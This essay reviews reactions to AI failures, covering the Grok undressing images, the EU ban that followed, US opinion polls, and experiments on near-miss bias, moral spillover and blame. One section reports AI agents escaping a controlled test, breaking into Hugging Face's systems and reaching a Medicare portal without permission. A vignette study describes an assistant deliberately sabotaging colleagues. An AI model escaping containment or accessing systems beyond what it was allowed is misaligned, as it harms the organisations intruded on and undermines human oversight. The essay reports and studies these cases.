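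Harm alone had not been enough to provoke such a response. 444 cites research by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which found that 181 websites for undressing people in photos together attracted more than 40 million visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026. Such tools had existed for years, but their users mostly made the pictures out of public view. Grok posted them on one of the world's best-known social networks, where both politicians and the women pictured could see them.

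Lawmakers worried more about what people do with AI than about what AI might do by itself. Michael McNamara, one of the members in charge of the package, said in European Parliament's *AI Act* that the apps "impact real people, overwhelmingly women". But lawmakers also decided to target AI systems as well as their users because models had rapidly become better at producing convincing likenesses, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Companies can avoid the ban by building in measures that restrict such pictures, so the law treats the fault as one that developers can fix.

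In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), published the day after the ban took effect, Suzanne Vergnolle asked whether enforcing Europe's existing rules would be better than adding a new law. X had filed three annual risk reports under the Digital Services Act without mentioning Grok, and one of them rated the spread of child abuse images as a "low risk item". Eleven months after the scandal, the Commission's investigation still had no outcome.

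The best argument for the ban is that the Digital Services Act covers deepfakes only when people share them on online platforms (Seck and Maier, 2026, *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*), so it can do little about an app that makes the pictures for private use. Vergnolle's point still applies to Grok, which posted its pictures on X.

On either view, the concern remained when the ban took effect, more than ten months after xAI's main restriction. That day, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services.

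### Agents that reached other people's computers

A chatbot produces text or pictures, and a person decides what to do with them. An agent is a language model that can also act. Its developer gives it a goal and tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs commands. The model chooses an action, reads the result and chooses the next one, often for hours without anyone approving each step. Sydney could only write that it wanted to hack computers, but an agent built on the same underlying technology can try to do it.

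Once an operator stops a chatbot, the remaining damage is mostly what people have read or copied. An agent may have acted on someone else's computer, and stopping it does not undo that. Its operator may also be slow to notice that anything has happened.

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a controlled test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, neither company knew at first what was happening. Agents also reached the Australian Medicare portal without permission, and Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed cases of their own.

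According to OpenAI's report, the attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them. By the definition used here, containment took at most four days. Although the attack ended before the public heard of it, it was not dismissed as a glitch. OpenAI later paused some of its training for two weeks, and Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into the breach. The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating AI companies, but Axios reported that it had started before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so the FTC investigation is not evidence of a reaction to the incident.

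President Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax" and opposed slowing its development, though he also met technology executives who, he said, had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. By late September Congress had done little, and the House of Representatives was in recess until November.

The press took the danger more seriously than it had in 2016, when Tay prompted jokes about Skynet. In an Associated Press article on 8 October, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) described AI that escapes human control as "once the stuff of science fiction" but now a more pressing concern. Some headlines overstated the evidence. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) covered a Politico poll in which most Americans apparently accepted that AI could destroy humanity, which people can believe without being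 terrified.

### What Americans told pollsters

Reuters and Ipsos surveyed 1,277 American adults online over four days ending on 20 September 2026. Of those surveyed, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. Slowing AI development would be good according to 55% and bad according to 13%.

In the same poll, 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society. That was up from 36% in August and the highest figure since Reuters and Ipsos began asking in March, but sampling error could produce a three-point difference between two polls of this size. August is also a poor baseline for the effect of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI's agents had already broken in by the end of July.

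Quinnipiac University's polling allows a better comparison because it surveyed Americans in both March and September. In September, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives and 34% expected more good than harm. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this as "little changed" since March. The summer's break-ins by AI agents, and the public warnings that followed from the companies that make the agents, had hardly affected the answer. One reason may be that the question asked about day-to-day life, which an attack on a technology company changes little for most people.

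Questions about catastrophe drew stronger answers. In the September poll, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". That total of 73% is not directly comparable with the 43% who told YouGov in June 2025 that they were concerned about AI ending the human race. YouGov asked whether AI *will* do so, and it is much easier to worry that something could potentially happen.

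Wording made a large difference elsewhere too. In an October poll by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos, 57% of Americans called AI bad for society, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. That is 18 points more than in the September Reuters and Ipsos poll, though opinion probably did not sour that much in a few weeks. Half of the September respondents were unsure or gave no answer, while nearly everyone in the October poll chose good or bad. Half of the October respondents also said AI was good for them personally.

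In the October poll, 73% of respondents saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, compared with 65% for eliminating many jobs and 33% for causing human extinction. Hacking was the danger most like what OpenAI's agents had done, so news of the agents may have influenced the answers. But people have worried about hackers for decades, and the pollsters did not ask where respondents' fear came from.

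Americans seemed to worry more about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a YouGov poll of 2,051 adults conducted from 16 to 18 September, found the same order, although most people also worried that AI would act on its own to harm people. Respondents preferred slowing AI development to stopping it.

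In the Associated Press poll, conducted with the research organisation NORC, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to make sure that AI stays under human control. Almost as many said the same about protecting workers, so the fear of losing control of AI had not replaced ordinary economic worries.

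### Why the response was stronger

Much of the reaction to Grok can be explained by its real victims. The lawsuits and police investigations depended on people who could show that they or their children were in the pictures, and the EU ban protects people like them. Injury explains less of the reaction to the agents, which had broken into organisations' systems, since most people who told pollsters they were worried had lost nothing. An identifiable injured person seems to make legal action much more likely, but people can worry about AI even when there isn't one.

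The greater capability of AI systems could also explain the reaction, and the agents did cause a more serious debate than Tay had. Capability is hard to separate from harm here, because the agents could not have reached outsiders without the ability to act. But three countries blocked Grok even though it showed no initiative and made pictures because people asked for them. A system does not have to be autonomous to cause a strong reaction if it can injure enough people.

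AI companies also sounded more alarmed. Microsoft had described Sydney's threats as a problem of tone, but by September 2026 leaders of major AI companies were calling for slower development. In the Reuters and Ipsos poll, 69% of Americans said they had followed that news. A researcher had just quit Anthropic over fears that AI could wipe out humanity. Evan Hubinger, who had collected Sydney's outbursts on an internet forum in 2023 and now worked at Anthropic, put the chance of that happening within ten years at more than 10%. Mostly specialists had read his warning in 2023, but Reuters now reported his view alongside a national poll.

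The timing supports this explanation. The September polls came about two months after the Hugging Face attack but within days of the companies' calls for a slowdown, so they may have measured the reaction to the warnings more than to the attack. But the attack may have helped alarm the companies, and so influenced public opinion partly through their warnings. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Americans may have believed the warnings because companies rarely speak against their own products, or they may have distrusted both the products and the people selling them.

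Earlier failures had probably also made officials less patient, as the Commission's January reminder of Grok's Holocaust material suggests. This fits Birkland's finding about accumulated events. Similar cases involving agents accumulated within months, and because several companies reported them, people could not easily blame one careless firm. There is less evidence that the accumulation changed public opinion, since Quinnipiac's figures hardly moved over the summer.

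Comparing these episodes with Tay also exaggerates how much the public had changed, because Grok's pictures and the agents' break-ins were among the most serious AI failures of 2026. A fairer comparison would be a 2026 chatbot that insulted people for a day and injured nobody. If people still laughed at that, the harm or the machines' abilities would explain the stronger response to Grok and the agents better than a general loss of patience with AI.

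## Experiments on near misses and on judging all AI by one failure

Chatbot failures in the news differ in more than one way, so it is hard to say why people laughed at one and sued over another. Experimenters can avoid this problem by giving people stories that are identical except for one detail. Such experiments on near misses suggest that a failure that ends harmlessly can make people feel safer, but those on moral spillover suggest that when one AI behaves badly, people think worse of other AIs too.

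### How near misses come to look like successes

Dillon and Tinsley asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager. Depending on the version they read, the manager's decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. The manager with the near miss got ratings similar to those of the successful one, and both were rated significantly higher than the one who failed, even though the near miss had avoided failure by luck.

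Further experiments tested whether near misses also change what people do. In one, Dillon and Tinsley showed everyone the same data about failures but gave one group an extra paragraph about near misses. People who had information about near misses tended to choose the riskier option because the risk felt lower to them.

Participants who felt less at risk had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Dillon and Tinsley suggest that the feeling of risk comes from quick associations, while the estimate comes from applying rules. If so, people could agree that one harmless chatbot failure proves little about the next and still feel reassured by it. A poll question about the likelihood of an AI disaster would not measure that change, but a question about worry might.

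Near misses seem to make even experts less cautious. *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) extended the research from space missions to natural disasters. According to a press release carried by Newswise, both professional risk experts and members of the public took fewer precautions after a near miss involving a flood or a possible hurricane.

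But near misses sometimes alarm people. In 2012, Tinsley and colleagues used scenarios such as an oil rig in the path of a dangerous storm to explain when near misses lead to complacency and when they lead to action. Dillon's summary of the answer, in *Close encounters*, is that people can read almost any near miss in two ways. If a stand of trees happens to save a house from a mudslide, the owner may conclude that the house is safe where it is (what Dillon calls a "resilient" near miss) or that only the trees prevented a disaster (a "vulnerable" one). People who had the vulnerable version in mind were more likely to protect themselves against the next hazard than people who had the resilient version. Reminding people of the harm that nearly happened was enough to counteract the reassurance.

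A chatbot failure can also be told as either a resilient or a vulnerable near miss. "Microsoft limits Bing's chats after odd replies" is the resilient version. The story becomes a vulnerable one if the writer adds that the bot had spent an hour urging a man to leave his wife, and that the next person might have been suicidal. On this account, the fix matters less than whether the story makes readers think about what could have happened.

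People may also differ in how they tend to interpret near misses. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a questionnaire, developed with 298 online respondents, that measures how strongly a person tends towards one reading of a near miss or the other. This tendency could help explain why some people saw Sydney as a warning shot and others as free publicity, though nobody is known to have given the questionnaire to either group.

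### Tests with real money and real storms

Most of these findings come from imagined situations, and experiments with real money have not fully reproduced them. In *Near-losses in insurance markets*, Heinrich, Seifert and Then (2019) tested 160 people in a laboratory in Essen, Germany. In each of 18 rounds, an animated roulette wheel with 18 fields decided whether uninsured players lost money. One field meant a loss, and the two fields beside it counted as near-losses. Players could buy or sell insurance before each spin. They knew the exact odds, so a near-loss gave them no new information, and any reaction to it would have been psychological.

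Some players privately stated a price for the insurance, under rules that made an honest answer the best strategy. Near-losses did not significantly change the prices they gave. Others traded in a market, where buyers offered about 0.26 units more after a near-loss, a rise of roughly 12% on the average bid. These buyers became more cautious, the opposite of what Dillon and Tinsley had found. Heinrich and colleagues think the traders were responding largely to what they expected other people to do.

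The experiment is a weak replication because it changed so much at once. A known chance of losing a few euros is very different from an uncertain chance of a disaster. Each player also saw only two near-losses on average, so the study could easily have missed a small effect on private prices. Heinrich and colleagues also describe a similar 2017 experiment by Wu and others, in which players became more cautious if the wheel stopped just before the losing field and less cautious if it stopped just after. That would make sense if stopping just before felt like a loss that almost happened.

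In a computer security experiment reported in *Heuristics and biases in cyber security dilemmas*, Rosoff, Cui and John (2013) found that people with an earlier near miss were significantly more likely to choose a safer response when the choices were described in terms of gains. Heinrich and colleagues cite the same study as an example of near misses making people take more risks, so the direction may depend on how the choice is presented. Of the hazards in this research, a security breach is probably the closest to a chatbot failure.

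Evidence from real disasters is mixed. Heinrich and colleagues cite field data from 1978 showing that people who had escaped flood damage by luck later let their insurance lapse. But Dillon cites a study of two hurricanes in 1996. Many South Carolina residents evacuated for the first, Bertha, which missed the state, and this unnecessary evacuation had only a minor effect on whether they left when the second, Fran, approached.

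de Wolf, Robinson and colleagues (2024), in *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian*, managed to question people during a near miss. They reached 871 residents of flood-prone parts of Florida by telephone over five days in 2019, while forecasters expected Dorian to strike, and questioned 255 of them again several months after it had failed to make landfall in the state. The residents had become less worried about floods. But they had first answered with a Category 5 hurricane approaching, and almost anyone would be calmer once it had gone. To show that the near miss made people complacent, the researchers would also have needed to know how worried the residents were before Dorian formed. Polls about Sydney lack the same kind of baseline.

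The best-known real case of near-miss bias occurred at NASA. Falling foam fatally damaged the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, and BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* notes that foam had struck the shuttle on at least seven earlier launches without causing a disaster. NASA was better at recording near misses when its leaders stressed safety. With AI, too, near-miss bias may do more damage inside companies than among newspaper readers, because company staff decide whether to release the next system.

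### Ten harmless failures in numbers

A harmless outcome may be a good reason to lower an estimate of danger a little. But according to the abstract of the 2012 paper, quoted in Schneier's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), people "illegitimately underestimate the danger" of later hazards. An example with invented numbers shows how a sensible adjustment can turn into an error.

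Suppose someone expects two public chatbot failures a year and thinks each has a 1 in 20 chance of causing serious harm. They then expect 2 × 1/20 = 0.10 serious harms a year, or one a decade. They are unsure about the 1 in 20, so they describe their belief with a Beta(1,19) distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a probability. Its average is 1/(1 + 19) = 1/20, and it works as if they had already seen 20 failures, 1 harmful and 19 harmless.

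Then ten failures happen in one year, all harmless. The person adds ten to the harmless count, which gives Beta(1,29) and an average of 1/30, and reasonably sees each failure as less dangerous than before. But there are now five times as many failures. If failures continue at that rate, the person should expect 10 × 1/30 = 0.33 serious harms a year, or one every three years.

| | Failures a year | Chance of serious harm in each | Serious harms a year |
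|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2 | 1 in 20 | 0.10 |
| After, counting both changes | 10 | 1 in 30 | 0.33 |
| After, with near-miss bias | 2 | 1 in 30 | 0.07 |

Someone with near-miss bias notices only that the failures were harmless, and so thinks the danger has fallen by a third when it has more than tripled.

These figures assume that every failure carries the same chance of harm and is independent of the others. Ten outbursts from one badly instructed bot would be closer to a single test than to ten. The figures also assume that the failures were harmless, which is hard to know when a chatbot has talked to vulnerable people in private. If journalists have merely become better at finding failures, the old figure of two a year was too low and the danger has not risen.

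The assumption that matters most is that ten failures a year will continue. Someone might reasonably think it was just a bad year. Even so, the expected harm rises unless the person now expects three failures a year or fewer, since 3 × 1/30 = 0.10. If the old expectation of two a year rests on *k* years of evidence, the usual way to combine it with the new year gives

(2*k* + 10) ÷ (*k* + 1) failures a year.

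With one year of earlier evidence, the answer is 6 failures and 0.20 serious harms. The ten new failures would leave the danger unchanged only if the person had seven years of evidence for the old rate.

The example also simplifies the psychology. Dillon and Tinsley found that people felt safer without necessarily changing their estimate of the probability, so a real person might still say "1 in 20" but worry less. The example itself assumes that people overlook the growing number of failures. They might well notice ten scandals in a year, and the bias would then be smaller.

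### When one AI counts against the others

Research on moral spillover starts from bad conduct rather than near misses. In the first experiment in *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025), 720 American adults read about a human or chatbot office assistant. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind. The damage disrupted its colleagues' work, and many employees were scolded. In the other version, the assistant downloaded ordinary software and nothing went wrong.

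Participants then rated the assistant, as well as either chatbot assistants or human assistants in general. Six of the questions asked how likely each was, on a scale from 1 to 7, to do bad things such as breaking the law against orders. Manoli and colleagues call the average "negative moral agency", meaning roughly an expectation of bad behaviour. The average rose both for chatbot assistants in general and for human assistants in general, and the difference between the two was not significant.

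The second experiment, with 684 participants, gave the assistant the name Ezal and asked about AIs or humans "in general". After Ezal the AI misbehaved, people thought worse of all AIs. After Ezal the human did the same thing, they thought no worse of humanity. The average ratings from both experiments are:

| Group rated | After ordinary conduct | After bad conduct | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 | +1.19 |
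| Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 | +0.82 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 | +1.10 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 | +0.10 |

Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard and write that people judged AIs "more harshly". One case of sabotage did worsen participants' view of AIs more than their view of humans, but they still expected less bad behaviour from AIs in general (3.61) than from humans in general (4.15). Perhaps people already knew of so much human wickedness that one more case made no difference.

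Manoli and colleagues explain this by suggesting that people see AIs as much alike and humans as varied, but they did not test this directly. In the second experiment, unlike the first, the assistant had a name, the groups were broader and everyone rated both groups. It is unclear which of these changes protected humanity's reputation, but none of them protected the reputation of AIs. A distinct name, such as Tay or Sydney, may therefore do little to stop people from judging other AIs by one AI's failure.

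The idea that people see AIs as alike came from Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), whose work Manoli and colleagues describe. Longoni and colleagues ran 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants about decisions in government welfare programmes. After an AI made a wrong decision, people lowered their opinion of other AIs with similar duties more than they lowered their opinion of other officials after a human mistake. Longoni and colleagues call this "algorithmic transference". Their participants read about errors, which are closer to most chatbot failures than deliberate sabotage is. The stakes were different, though, because a welfare office can refuse people money and Tay could only insult them.

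Both sets of experiments suggest that a single failure can damage the reputation of a whole technology. Manoli and colleagues measured opinions straight after people had read the story, so their results can't show that concern lasts. They suggest that future studies follow up weeks or months later. Their results also don't quite measure concern, because someone can expect chatbots to misbehave without thinking that AI threatens society.

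### Whom people blame

*Attributions of Morality and Mind to Artificial Intelligence after Real-World Moral Violations* (Shank and DeSanti, 2018) presented participants with seven events that the media had covered, and varied whether the violation occurred and whether participants learned about the AI's algorithm. Among those who read that the violation had occurred, only 43.5% were sure that anything morally wrong had happened. This suggests that the reception of such failures may be mild because more than half of the audience doesn't see a clear wrong.

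The study's abstract names only one of the seven events, an AI beauty judge that chose mostly light-skinned winners. A later paper, *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025), mentions racist parole decisions as another. Neither source shows whether Tay was included, so the 43.5% should not be cited as a finding about Tay.

After a violation, participants saw the AI's conduct as more wrong, but not that of the organisation, the programmer or the users. In Tay's case, by contrast, newspapers mostly blamed Twitter users, though with an AI beauty judge there is no such obvious culprit.

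People still tend to blame a machine less than a person for the same act. *How Do People Judge the Immorality of Artificial Intelligence Versus Humans* (Wilson, Stefanik and Shank, 2022) compared wrongs by AIs that people had reported encountering with nearly identical versions in which the wrongdoers were human. Participants judged the humans' actions more wrong, more blameworthy and more intentional. In their own words, they often described the AIs as programmed and therefore unable to intend the result. This reasoning resembles the argument that Sydney was only a text predictor, and it makes a failure easier to excuse.

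How human an AI seems can change whom people blame for its failures. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, asked 180 people about cases based on real incidents, including Google Photos' labelling of black people as gorillas. Participants divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, the programmer, the company and the government. For each extra point they gave the AI on a seven-point scale of "mind", they assigned it about 4 percentage points more of the responsibility and the company about 3 percentage points less.

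Joo then tried to change how much of a mind people saw in an AI. In one experiment with 163 participants, some read about an AI with a height, a hobby and a favourite film. One such AI was called Tay but was not Microsoft's bot. It was described as a tall 30-year-old man with a dog, and it decided the order in which medical workers got vaccines. The human details made people blame the AI more but did not make them blame the company less, because this time they could give each party as much blame as they liked. In a last experiment with 101 people, who again had to divide 100% of the blame, the company's share fell when the AI seemed more human, but the drop was only just statistically significant.

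It is therefore uncertain whether a company escapes blame when its chatbot seems human. If blame is a fixed amount, more for the bot means less for someone else, but people outside an experiment can be angry with both. Joo also notes that the AI always received less blame than the company. The effect may also be small for ordinary chatbots, since the 975 Americans surveyed by Ladak and colleagues rated ChatGPT about as capable of feeling pleasure and pain as a rock. Sydney, which talked about love and freedom, probably seemed much more human.

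The human details that made people blame the AI more did not make them feel more threatened by it, or like or trust it less. This result is less prominent, but it is the most useful one for understanding public concern about AI. People can evidently blame an AI more without fearing it more, so an experiment that finds more blame has not shown that people will worry about AI.

Studies disagree on whether people blame an AI more when someone is injured. Manoli and colleagues describe a study by Hong in which 248 people read about car accidents and blamed a self-driving car more than a human driver, with a larger gap for more severe accidents. But in a study of 513 people by Stuart and Kneer, participants blamed an AI less than a human or a corporation when its decision caused harm. Stuart and Kneer think a bad outcome leads people to look for a human who can be held responsible. That would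 be consistent with the lawsuits over Grok and ChatGPT, in which the injured sued companies.

### Why the predictions conflict

Participants in near-miss studies judge how dangerous a hazard is, and they take a harmless outcome as a sign of safety. Spillover studies instead lead people to judge what kind of agent would behave as described. A harmless outcome reassures them little, because a failed attempt at sabotage still shows that the agent meant to do harm.

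A chatbot failure can prompt either near-miss bias or spillover, because people may respond to its outcome or to its apparent character. Near-miss bias should be stronger when no harm is visible, when the cause looks like a fluke or an outsider's trick, and when people learn at the same time that the chatbot failed and that the failure ended well. Most newspaper readers learned about Tay this way. Spillover should be stronger when somebody has already suffered, when the bot's behavior seems intentional, and when there is no outsider to blame. The office assistant in Manoli and colleagues' story meets all of these conditions. Sydney seemed to have intentions and no trolls had corrupted it, but nobody was visibly hurt.

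These predictions come from separate experiments, and none of the studies described here compared the two reactions directly. The same person could also have both. Someone who read about Sydney might think less of chatbots but feel more confident that companies can control them. A survey would then show more distrust or more confidence depending on the question.

### The untested effect of a quick fix

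None of these experiments varied how quickly an operator corrected an AI's failure. In the near-miss studies, luck prevents the disaster, and in Manoli and colleagues' story, nobody repairs the assistant. The experiments therefore neither support nor refute the idea that fast containment itself calms people about AI.

Researchers also study "service recovery", meaning how customers respond when a company makes up for a mistake. Such studies of chatbots would be relevant here only if they measured worry about AI. If a customer forgives an airline's chatbot after a quick apology and a refund, that shows the airline can keep a customer, but it doesn't show whether the failure made the customer more worried about AI.

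A suitable experiment would not be hard to run. Participants could all read about the same chatbot failure, with some told it was fixed in three hours and others told it took three weeks. Half of each group would also read that the bot had injured someone, which would separate the effect of speed from the effect of harm. The researchers would ask participants about AI in general immediately afterwards and again six months later. Manoli and colleagues calculated that they needed 787 people to detect a small effect in a design with four groups, so about 800 would be enough for the first round, plus extra to allow for dropouts. A fifth group that read about the failure but not about any fix would show whether news of a repair calms people.

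Even a good result would apply only partly to the news. Short written scenarios (vignettes) present the facts plainly to people who have agreed to pay attention. Manoli and colleagues also excluded about 18% of their recruits, mostly for failing checks on what they had read. News readers skim, often see the joke before the facts, and hear from the company and its critics at the same time, and many people never hear the story.

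People may also react more strongly to imagined events than to real ones. Reinhardt, in *Imagining Worse than Reality*, compared people who had evacuated from a real hurricane with survey respondents who considered hypothetical ones, and found stronger reactions to the hypothetical disasters. If the same is true of AI, experiments that use vignettes exaggerate how much one failure changes people's minds.

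Participants in most of these vignette studies also judge alone, whereas users of Twitter and Reddit decided together, through thousands of posts, whether Tay and Sydney were funny or frightening. In Heinrich and colleagues' experiment, near-losses clearly changed behaviour only when participants had to think about what others would do. Dillon considers it an open question which view prevails when some members of a group see a near miss as a sign of resilience and others as a sign of vulnerability.
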